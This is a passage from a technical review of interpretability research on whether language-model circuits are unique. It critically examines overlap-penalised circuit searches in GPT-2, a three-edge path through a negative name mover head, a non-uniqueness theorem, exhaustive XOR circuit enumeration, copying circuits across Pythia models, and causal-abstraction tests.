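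Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. When faithfulness is monotonic, finding the smallest set of components that includes at least one from every blocking set gives the smallest faithful circuit, called a cardinally minimal circuit. A circuit needs both paths of an AND gate because each is a blocking set by itself, but it needs only one path of an OR gate because the two together form a single blocking set.

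Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on image models with between 8 and 72 components. For a digit classifier with 31 neurons, an ordinary search took about 0.3 seconds, but only 19 per cent of its circuits stayed faithful under every small change to the input. A search that proved this property at each step took about ten minutes and found circuits with an average of 16 neurons, compared with 13 for the ordinary search. Such proofs are still difficult for transformers.

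## Circuits with little overlap that perform the same task

In 2026, researchers searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different edges. Their method penalises each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. They found two IOI circuits that choose the right name on every prompt and have an IoU of 4.1 per cent. If both circuits work, most of the edges in either one are not necessary for the task. The circuits for a task still share some edges, and on IOI a handful of these seem to account for most of the performance.

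### A penalty for overlap

The method, Overlap-Aware Sheaf Repulsion (OASR), extends DiscoGP, which learns a mask for every edge. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) define a sheaf (in the sense of a bundle of hay, not the mathematical object) as a set of edges and weights that preserves the model's behaviour when run in isolation. They set everything outside the sheaf to zero because they think circuits that cannot work alone are rarely worth discovering. OASR selects only edges, so its sheaves are edge-level circuits under zero ablation.

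DiscoGP's loss has three terms:

fidelity = −Σ log *p*(*ŷ* | *x*)

completeness = −Σ Σₖ (1/*K*) log *p̃*(*y*ₖ | *x*)

sparsity = (1/|*E*|) Σ σ(*l*ₑ), over all edges *e*

Here *ŷ* is the full model's answer to prompt *x*, *p* is the probability the circuit assigns to that answer, and *p̃* is the probability the model assigns to each of the *K* possible answers once the circuit is removed. The completeness term is lowest when the model without the circuit assigns all *K* answers equal probability. The search adjusts a number *l*ₑ for each edge, σ(*l*ₑ) is roughly the probability of keeping that edge, and |*E*| is the number of edges in the model.

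OASR adds a fourth term:

overlap = (1/|*E*|) Σ σ(*l*ₑ), over the edges *e* in *R*

where *R* is the set of edges already selected. The total loss is

fidelity + λₛ · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λₒ · overlap

and the λs set the weight of each term. Keeping a new edge adds λₛ/|*E*| to the loss, while reusing an old one adds (λₛ + λₒ)/|*E*|. If λₒ were twice λₛ, an old edge would cost three times as much as a new one. The search would then reuse an edge only if it improved fidelity or completeness enough to justify the extra cost.

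### How different the circuits are

The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, about 96 of which they share. If the researchers had drawn circuits of these sizes at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the expected overlap would be

shared edges = 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 ≈ 46

IoU = 46 / (1,158 + 1,289 − 46) ≈ 1.9 per cent

The OASR paper describes the observed overlap as close to chance, but it is about twice the chance level. That level also assumes that edges are drawn evenly from the whole model, whereas two circuits that favoured the same layers would overlap more by accident. The two circuits in this pair are not matched for layer, because their edges into MLPs are spread quite differently across the middle layers and most of their shared edges are in early layers.

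The pair also has the lowest IoU the researchers found. In a series of 20 penalised searches, the first circuit had 918 edges and the second had 949, including 213 reused from the first despite the penalty, so the IoU was 12.9 per cent. Two searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, gave 18.5 per cent.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Docstring and on six grammar tests from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In the gender agreement test, "Margaret is describing" should continue with "herself", not "himself". In the noun agreement tests, "This woman sees these" should continue with "eyes", not "eye". A circuit is correct if it gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

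| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Edge IoU, with penalty | Edge IoU, without penalty | Node IoU, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% / 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| BLiMP | 96.8% / 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 66.9% |
| Gender agreement | 96.0% / 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| Number agreement | 98.0% / 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Noun agreement | 100% / 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
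| Noun agreement, irregular nouns | 100% / 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 49.0% |
| Noun agreement, with an adjective | 98.5% / 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 67.2% |
| Noun agreement, both | 100% / 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 71.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9% / 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

The circuits in each pair share far more nodes than edges. The OASR researchers conclude that they differ mainly in how information flows between components, and less in which components they use. This would be important evidence about path preservation, since much the same heads and MLPs could then do a task when connected in different ways. But the node overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit that keeps only 3 or 4 per cent of the edges can easily include most of the nodes. The two IOI circuits contain 67.7 and 73.0 per cent of the model's nodes, and random sets of those sizes would have a node IoU of about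 54 per cent, compared with the observed 64.2.

Overlap between circuits for different tasks depends just as heavily on the unit of measurement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six tasks in several models. In the Gemma-2 models, the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks had a component IoU between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic had the same components. The IoU of single neurons was at most 0.19 in every model, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. Since two circuits can share all their components and serve different tasks, a high node IoU is weak evidence of a common mechanism. Whether a low edge IoU is good evidence of different mechanisms depends on how many of the edges matter.

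### Twenty circuits for one task

The researchers next ran 20 searches for each task, with and without the penalty. The table gives the IOI results and a calculation for 20 random circuits of the same average size as the penalised ones.

| IOI circuits | Average edges | Edges in all 20 | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
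| With penalty | 928.5 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| Random | 928.5 | 0 | about 14,300 | – |

On the other tasks, the 20 penalised circuits had between 9 and 37 edges in common. Edges found in all 20 penalised circuits made up 0.15 per cent of those found in at least one for IOI, and less than 1 per cent for every task. The researchers interpret these figures as evidence against a common core.

That ratio is a poor measure of similarity because adding another circuit can never raise it. Suppose a task has a core of 1,000 edges and each search independently finds 90 per cent of them. Any two circuits would then have an IoU of about 82 per cent, but only about 12 per cent of the core (0.9²⁰) would appear in all 20 circuits.

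The same data show considerable agreement between the circuits. The 20 penalised IOI circuits contain 18,570 edges counting repeats, but only 7,382 different ones, about half as many as random circuits would use. Each of these edges appears in 2.5 circuits on average, and two circuits must share at least 79 edges on average, three times the 27 expected by chance. Eleven edges appear in all 20 circuits, while the expected number for random circuits is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

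Results in Pythia-160M were similar, but the circuits were larger and less accurate. Its penalised IOI circuits averaged 2,215 edges and 79.6 per cent accuracy, and had 39 edges in common.

Removing the first penalised IOI circuit from GPT-2 small reduced accuracy to 45.8 per cent, although the second circuit scored 99.1 per cent by itself. The removal left 736 of the second circuit's 949 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, the second should still have been able to do the task. The remaining model must either have lost something the second circuit needs or contain other signals that interfere with it. The 213 edges the circuits share are an obvious place to look for what it lost.

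The OASR researchers argue that their alternative circuits, unlike backup heads, which become useful only after damage, are all active when the model runs normally. The experiments do not establish this, because testing a circuit with everything else set to zero shows that it can do the task alone, but not that it contributes in the intact model.

### A path of three edges

To look for a common core, the researchers took the edges that several IOI circuits shared. These edges may not be connected, so the researchers kept only those on a complete path from input to output. The resulting circuits still worked as they became smaller, and one with 11 edges was more than 90 per cent accurate. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit therefore raise accuracy by less than 10 points. The researchers acknowledge that some of these extra edges may be noise.

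They then searched exhaustively within the 11 edges for the smallest circuit that still worked and found a single path:

Input → MLP 0 → value input of head 10.7 → Output

On its own, this path chose the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts.

This is surprising, because head 10.7 is a negative name mover and normally lowers the logit of the right answer. The OASR paper does not explain how a path through this head could favour "Mary". A plausible explanation is that the three-edge circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head has no information about which positions to attend to.

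1. With zeros in place of its query and key inputs, the head gives every position the same score. Its attention is therefore uniform. The example sentence has 14 tokens up to the final "to", so each gets a weight of 1/14.
2. The value input supplies MLP 0's version of the token at each position.
3. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" gets a total weight of 2/14 and "Mary" gets 1/14.
4. The head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, and so lowers "John" more than "Mary".

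If *s* is the amount by which the head would lower a name's logit when attending only to that name, then

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (2*s*_John − *s*_Mary) / 14

ignoring bias terms, the effects of other words and the final normalisation. If *s* is 7 for both names, "John" falls by 1.0 and "Mary" by 0.5, so "Mary" wins. The path gives the wrong answer only if the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". Differences of this kind between names could account for some of the 13.3 per cent of prompts it gets wrong.

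This explanation is an inference, but *Copy Suppression* provides evidence for step 4 by examining the weights along nearly the same path. It gives head 10.7 the output of MLP 0 for one token at a time and calculates the effect on every logit. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself is among the ten that the head suppresses most. The paper does not examine uniform attention or the three-edge circuit. Mentioning "Mary" once more earlier in the sentence would be a simple test of the explanation, because both names would then occur twice and the path should lose most of its preference.

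The path would then be choosing the name that occurs less often, which does not require the duplicate token heads, the S-inhibition heads or the name movers of the usual IOI circuit. In the intact model, the name movers control where head 10.7 attends. They write a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream, the head's query picks it up, and the head attends back to "Mary". *Copy Suppression* tested this matching for every token in the vocabulary, using the direction that predicts a token as the query. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the head gave its highest score to the same token. Removing the query input would therefore make the head favour the right answer instead of suppressing it.

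The three-edge circuit thus has both structural and functional path preservation, but it probably gets the answer by a different method from the intact model. It also shows a drawback of zero ablation, which Yu and colleagues prefer. Deleting a signal can give a component a useful role it doesn't normally have.

### Can the model do without this path?

The researchers initially found that IOI circuits depended heavily on the three edges. Removing them from the OASR circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, about chance. When they prohibited the edges from the start, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The two circuits with an IoU of 4.1 per cent both scored 100 per cent, so each very likely contains at least one of the three edges.

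They nevertheless argue that the path is not essential, because IOI mixes sentences in which the repeated name comes second ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") with sentences in which it comes first ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). When they prohibited the three edges and searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found circuits that worked well with less than 3.5 per cent of the model's edges.

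However, separating the two orders makes the task much easier. If the repeated name always comes second, the answer is always the first name in the sentence, and a circuit can copy that name without detecting that the other one is repeated. With the reverse order, it can copy the second name. Either rule would give the wrong answer on every prompt with the other order. The separate circuits may therefore show only that the model has paths for copying a name from a fixed position.

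Splitting the task is somewhat justified if the model treats the two orders differently. Wu and colleagues, who found different circuits for different templates, argue that no single circuit can explain a task that may appear in countless templates. But all 20 penalised circuits for the mixed task include the same three edges, so the search has at least one solution that works for both orders.

The researchers also removed the three edges from the full model, leaving all other edges in place.

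| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input → MLP 0 | 99.9% |
| MLP 0 → value input of 10.7 | 99.9% |
| 10.7 → Output | 99.8% |
| MLP 0 → value input of 10.7, and 10.7 → Output | 31.6% |
| Input → MLP 0, and 10.7 → Output | 31.4% |
| Input → MLP 0, and MLP 0 → value input of 10.7 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

These results are puzzling because removing any one edge already breaks the path, so removing a second cannot break it further. The damage from the second removal would have to come through other paths, but few are available. Once head 10.7 has lost its edge to the output, its value input can affect the answer only through the MLP in its own layer and the components of layer 11. Removing the edge from MLP 0 to that value input still lowers accuracy from 99.8 to 31.6 per cent.

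This pattern would make sense if there were three parallel signals and any two were enough. A chain should not behave this way, especially one that passes through a head that normally makes the right answer less likely. The scores after two removals are well below 50 per cent, so if the test only compares the two names, the damaged model usually picks the wrong one.

The OASR paper does not explain the pattern in its main text or appendices. An unusual interaction between components could be responsible, or the labels or evaluation code could contain a mistake. The results need replication before they can support any conclusion about how the path works.

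The scores for the first three removals come from the full model, which has many other paths. The researchers, however, describe the removals as taking place within the three-edge circuit and cite them as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. In the isolated circuit, removing any edge would break the only path from the input, so the output could no longer depend on the names. Each edge is therefore indispensable to that circuit, though perhaps not to the model.

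If removing the three edges reduces the full model to 31 per cent, this would also explain why the 20 circuits do well on completeness. Removing any circuit that contains all three edges would disable the task, whatever its other 900 edges do. Good completeness scores would then be weak evidence that those other edges belong in the circuit.

### A theorem about non-uniqueness

The OASR researchers also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits with little overlap. A large model has so many possible circuits that some of them should have nearly the same effect on the output by coincidence. They call this the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. Their theorem relies on three assumptions:

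- **Additivity.** Each component adds a separate term to the residual stream, and ablation replaces that term with a fixed value. There are no normalisation layers.
- **A safe margin.** On every prompt, the full model's top answer leads by at least γ, and a circuit changes each logit by at most δ, which is less than γ/2.
- **Linearity.** On the prompts in question, each edge contributes a fixed amount to the logits, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions, apart from a small error η.

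The theorem then states that if two sets of edges have an IoU of at most τ, and their total contributions differ by at most δ on every prompt, both circuits keep the model's full accuracy. Small differences don't reduce accuracy because of the margin. If the top answer leads by 2.0 and no logit moves by more than 0.9, it still leads by at least 0.2.

So far the theorem takes for granted that two such sets exist. To show that they do, the researchers use a counting argument:

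1. Describe each circuit of *s* edges by its total contribution to every measured logit on every prompt. This is a list of *D* numbers.
2. If no edge contributes more than *B* to any logit, each number lies between −*sB* and *sB*. Divide this range into intervals of width δ.
3. The number of possible combinations of intervals, or bins, is at most *K* = (⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ.
4. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin, so their contributions differ by at most δ.
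5. If one bin contains more circuits than could all overlap heavily with any one of them, some pair in that bin has an IoU of at most τ.

The argument has a gap in step 4. Sharing a bin shows that two circuits have similar effects, but not that either behaves like the full model, since two useless circuits could easily share a bin. The proof requires both circuits to be close to the model, which follows from the margin assumption rather than the counting.

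The linearity assumption also removes the role of paths, because it means an edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges the circuit keeps. But in the three-edge circuit, each edge contributes nothing without the other two. The approximation is most reasonable for small changes to the full model, but these circuits delete about 97 per cent of its edges.

Even if we accept the assumptions, the counting argument works only for very small sets of prompts. Step 5 requires *K* to be smaller than 1 divided by the probability that two random circuits overlap too much. For circuits of 928 edges in GPT-2 small, a τ of 4.1 per cent allows up to 73 shared edges. Two random circuits share 27 edges on average and more than 73 about twice in 10¹⁵ draws, so *K* can be at most about 4 × 10¹⁴. Each additional number in the list at least doubles *K*, and 2⁴⁹ exceeds this limit. The argument therefore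 guarantees a low-overlap pair for at most about 48 numbers, such as one logit on each of 48 prompts.

The proof counts only one edge for each head and MLP, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small instead of 32,491. With so few edges, it is even harder to guarantee that low-overlap pairs exist. They may still exist without that guarantee, so the experiments are much better evidence for non-uniqueness than the theorem is.

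### Does the scoring make the task too easy?

The OASR experiments count an IOI answer as correct whenever the right name is more probable than the other name. This standard is lenient because a circuit can pass even if it gives both names almost no probability. The three-edge path probably passes this way, since head 10.7 lowers the logits of words that appear in the sentence. That circuit would rarely produce either name if its answer could be any token in the vocabulary.

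Yu and colleagues defend scoring by task accuracy. They argue that a circuit should only have to preserve the specified task, and that comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary unfairly penalises it for losing unrelated abilities. How convincing this is for IOI depends on whether the task is only to choose the right name or also to recognise that a name should come next.

The OASR researchers tested the effect of the standard by running Edge Pruning repeatedly with two losses. One rewards a circuit for giving the right answer, as DiscoGP does. The other, Edge Pruning's usual loss, rewards it for matching the model's full output distribution.

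| Task and loss | Lowest IoU between two circuits | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer | 0.064 | 320 | 35 | 98.65% |
| IOI, full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 226 | 96.95% |
| Docstring, right answer | 0.109 | 1,749 | 329 | 99.75% |
| Docstring, full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 1,570 | 88.25% |

With the stricter loss, the lowest IoU on IOI rises from 0.064 to 0.340, and nearly half of an average circuit's edges appear in every circuit. Random IOI circuits of these sizes would have an IoU below 0.01 with either loss, so the circuits' larger size does not explain the increased overlap. Much of the variety among circuits therefore depends on using a loss that only requires them to rank two answers.

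The model may still have more than one way to choose the name. The OASR researchers argue that the stricter loss makes circuits keep edges that preserve the output in general and have little to do with the task. Such edges could be the same in every circuit and raise the IoU, even if the edges that choose the name still varied. A rough calculation shows that this could explain much of the increase from 0.064 to 0.340. Two circuits of 320 edges with an IoU of 0.064 share about 38 edges. Adding the same 179 edges to both would give two circuits of 499 edges that share 217, with an IoU of 0.28.

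ACDC also finds different circuits when it tests the heads in each layer in a different order. It normally uses numerical order, which is arbitrary. The researchers changed the order and kept the same threshold. With signals from corrupted prompts, the IOI circuits averaged 353 edges and 91 per cent accuracy, and 174 edges, about half of an average circuit, appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and 88 per cent accuracy, and 302 edges, about 14 per cent of an average circuit, appeared in all of them. The zero-ablation circuits are six times as large, so they may simply contain more edges that have little effect.

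Changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuits that EAP found. But these circuits performed relatively poorly, so their differences are weaker evidence that the model has several good circuits.

A stricter test would penalise overlap while requiring circuits to match the model's full output distribution. The researchers could not add their penalty directly to Edge Pruning because of how that method controls the number of edges. It is therefore unknown how little two circuits could overlap if both had to match that distribution.

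## Whether two faithful circuits compute the same thing

Two circuits can both reproduce a model's output but compute it in different ways, just as two programs can check a list for duplicates, one by sorting it and the other by counting. To decide whether the circuits are the same mechanism, we need evidence about what happens inside them, or about inputs on which different mechanisms would give different outputs.

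### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, which computes XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1). They ran every circuit by itself and kept the ones that made no mistakes. Their definition of a circuit requires at least one path from input to output, so every candidate had structural path preservation.

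The network has 18 edges, which gives 262,144 possible sets of edges. Requiring perfect accuracy rules out almost all of them but still leaves 85 circuits.

They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activations. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. One neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, if a neuron adds two earlier signals that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on".

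The 45,543 interpretations describe at most 85 different sets of operations, because the arithmetic inside a given circuit is the same under every interpretation. The number of interpretations is therefore less of a concern than the number of circuits, although some of the 85 circuits may differ only by edges that have little effect.

The number of interpretations grows quickly with the width of the network. The median network had 38 interpretations when its hidden layers had two neurons and 910,000 when they had five, and no network had exactly one. These counts include only circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network, so the true numbers are higher. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the count, up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.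 Each of these can be joined to the complete earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that training methods that encourage sparsity are only weakly related to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, its networks collapsed to one causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits increased. If this finding is right, a network can have many circuits but only one mechanism.

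### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data, with 703 words of matched length in each band, and added a control condition that drew from all four. They ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts for each of five Pythia models in each of the five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

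| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands share slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band. The gap is statistically reliable in every model but only about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs on a band, yet the circuits from those runs worked equally well on each other's prompts.

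To look for specialised parts, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions. This strict core performs poorly by itself in the larger models. They added the edges specific to one band and measured

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band's own prompts

A value of 1 means that the added edges help every band equally, and a value near 0 means that they help only their own band. The value was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.97 in the others. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point.

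The paper defines the band-specific edges in this test as those found in only one condition, but this definition doesn't fit its results. In all five models, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore probably added every edge in a band's circuit outside the strict core, including many that other bands share, which would make high transfer much less surprising.

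A looser core, made up of the edges that Makou and colleagues found in at least three of the five conditions, provides better evidence. In every model above 70 million parameters, it closed at least 99 per cent of the performance gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The heads in the strict core also fit the standard account of copying. Previous token heads are over-represented among them, and in Pythia-1b they include every head the researchers classified as an induction head.

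The circuits are not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others, which could explain the difference without a second mechanism. For unknown reasons, the model's answer also settles later for rare words, at 78 to 90 per cent of its depth, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words.

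Circuits also had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Makou and colleagues attribute this to resampling, since the advantage disappeared under zero ablation. In the larger models, this is weak evidence, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy to almost nothing. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling. Some specialisation therefore remains possible.

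The researchers repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Rarer words did not consistently have larger circuits this time, and the difference in transfer between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

Overlap also predicted function poorly across methods. In Pythia-1.4b, EAP-IG circuits the same size as the ACDC circuits had an IoU of 0.28 with them but an accuracy of 2 per cent. Ranking edges separately can leave them disconnected, which is why Makou and colleagues preferred ACDC. They do not report how much of the failure came from broken paths.

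### Why source-level scores cannot settle the question

At source level, the strict core scored between 51 and 99 per cent, compared with 12 to 62 per cent at edge level. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A researcher who ran only the source-level test on Pythia-1.4b would conclude that the strict core could do nearly the whole task, but its own edges support an accuracy of about 12 per cent.

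This inflation is especially misleading in comparisons between circuits, because any two circuits with the same source nodes get the same source-level score.

### What transfer and swapping can detect

Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between prompts. They took the residual stream at the final position from a run on a prompt in one band, inserted it at the same layer in a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model gave the first prompt's answer. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94 per cent of the time at the best layer. Success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

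The swap shows that the model stores its answer in the same form for rare and common words. It reveals less about how the model finds the answer, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b. By then the residual stream may already contain the target word, and different mechanisms could have put it there. The experiment also used the full model, so it did not compare the extracted circuits.

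To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicates whether the model should copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the later attention heads impaired copying but not recall, while removing the later MLPs had the opposite effect.

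ACDC then extracted circuits for each rule in those six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.211 and scored 57.7 per cent on each other's prompts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two rules' answers. The transfer efficiency was −0.056, so the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

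This control is useful, but it covers an easier case than the one in dispute. The two rules require different answers to the same query, so a circuit for one rule should fail on the other. Two different mechanisms that both copied the right word would pass the transfer test, just as a program that finds duplicates by sorting and one that finds them by counting would pass each other's tests.

### One mechanism or several?

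Makou and colleagues conclude that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where they describe the low-overlap IOI circuits they found with OASR as distinct mechanisms that coexist in the model. Jingcheng Niu co-wrote both papers.

Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because their evidence differs. The copying circuits overlap far more than the IOI pair with an IoU of 4.1 per cent, and they had to pick the right word from the whole vocabulary. The IOI circuits only had to rank two names, with everything outside the circuits set to zero. Both sets also have a core that accounts for most of the performance, and the IOI core may be as small as three edges.

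Removing edges from the intact model would help to separate the two views. Suppose circuits A and B both perform a task.

| Edges removed from the full model | If A and B are separate routes | If a shared core does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Edges only in A | Still works | Still works |
| Edges only in B | Still works | Still works |
| Both of these sets | Fails | Still works |
| Edges in both circuits | Still works | Fails |

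These predictions assume that the model has no third route and that separate routes do not meet at a shared final step. Neither paper removes the shared and unshared edges separately. Makou and colleagues found that removing any one of their copying circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5 per cent, usually to 0. This drop may not count against separate routes, because two typical circuits in Pythia-1.4b share about half of their edges, so removing one also damages the other. The researchers acknowledge that only targeted removal of several circuits could establish that the model has independent pathways.

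Even if removing both sets of unshared edges broke the model, A and B might still compute the same thing. Two induction heads can send the same signal to one S-inhibition head, and either head alone might be enough. To show that A and B work differently, researchers would have to change an intermediate quantity, such as the position of the repeated name, and find that the change affected only one circuit. Alternatively, they could use prompts on which the two proposed mechanisms give different answers.

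### Prompts that the original algorithm should fail

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts of this kind for the published IOI circuit. According to the usual account, the circuit discards the repeated name and outputs the other one. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice, and in another version made "Mary" occur three times. The correct answer was still "Mary" in both versions.

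| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

As expected, the full model became less confident, but the circuit did not. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the circuit's missing paths. In the published circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path through the duplicate token heads to the end of the sentence. Mean ablation removes the corresponding path from the second "Mary", so the circuit never receives the signal that would lower its confidence. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the circuit.

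A standard IOI prompt could not reveal this error, because it has only one repeated name. When the researchers looked for new circuits for the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, with extra edges from the added tokens. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92 per cent when "Mary" appeared twice and 85 per cent when it appeared three times. The original circuit therefore seems to have been missing paths rather than using the wrong components.

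New prompts can expose circuits that give the right answers for the wrong reasons, but only if the different reasons would lead to different answers on those prompts. Two circuits could agree on a hundred new templates and still reach their answers differently.

### Interventions inside and outside the circuit

A smaller XOR network has two hidden layers of two neurons. Two of its circuits give the right answer on all four inputs. Neither is clearly better on noisy inputs or on inputs scaled up from 1 to 10, so their outputs are not enough to determine which better explains the network. Interventions can provide further evidence.

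An intervention inside a circuit gives a new value to a neuron that the circuit shares with the full network. If the circuit describes that neuron's role correctly, the circuit's output and the network's output should change by the same amount. With values from the neuron's normal range, one of the two circuits tracked the network slightly better. Extreme values were less informative, and most circuits passed, probably because these neurons use the tanh function, which levels off, so very large inputs all have much the same effect.

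If a circuit is a full explanation, changing a neuron it omits should not change the network's answer. Setting such neurons to ordinary values had little effect for either circuit. Extreme values did change the answer, and neither circuit could predict this.

Interventions inside the circuit can therefore detect a component with the wrong role, while interventions outside it can detect a missing influence. Extreme values make both tests harder to interpret, because a circuit may fail only in states that the network never reaches. Another version of the outside test corrupts random or deliberately damaging subsets of the excluded components instead of all of them. This can catch a circuit that works only because the errors from the excluded components happen to cancel. But choosing a new subset for each prompt may exploit noise and make even a faithful circuit fail.

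These tests compare a circuit with the model that contains it, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart. Two alternative circuits may not have such counterparts. If one uses a name's position and the other counts how often names occur, the second may have no component that corresponds to the S-inhibition heads in the first.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares each circuit with a proposed algorithm instead of comparing the circuits directly. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm and a part of the network that is supposed to hold its value. They copy that part's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

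Take two ways to compute XOR from inputs A and B:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

To find out whether a neuron holds "A OR B" or "B AND NOT A", which an ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish, we run the network on (1, 1), save the neuron's activation, and insert it during a run on (0, 0). If the neuron holds "A OR B", this changes its value from 0 to 1. The other part of the first formula is still true, so the output should become 1. If the neuron holds "B AND NOT A", its value is 0 for both inputs, so the output should stay at 0.

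Even this test does not guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto its neurons with a perfect score. Each algorithm had at least one such mapping, so the network passed as an implementation of both.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interchange interventions distinguish explanations better than ablation because they test each one more strictly. However, they score one proposed algorithm at a time, so two incompatible algorithms could both score well. If researchers allow very flexible mappings between an algorithm and a network, they can get good scores even when the network does not use the algorithm. The paper cites work that found such high-scoring explanations in networks with random weights.

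It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and reporting all explanations that fit equally well. Two circuits that both match an algorithm are therefore good candidates for being the same mechanism only if rival algorithms match them less well. Causal abstraction also cannot detect an algorithm that nobody has proposed.

### Comparing mechanisms without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition doesn't require a description of the algorithm. Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva generate variants of a model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact.

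Their method, called Congruity, compares two models as follows:

1. Make a variant of each model.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert the internal activations of one model into those of another.
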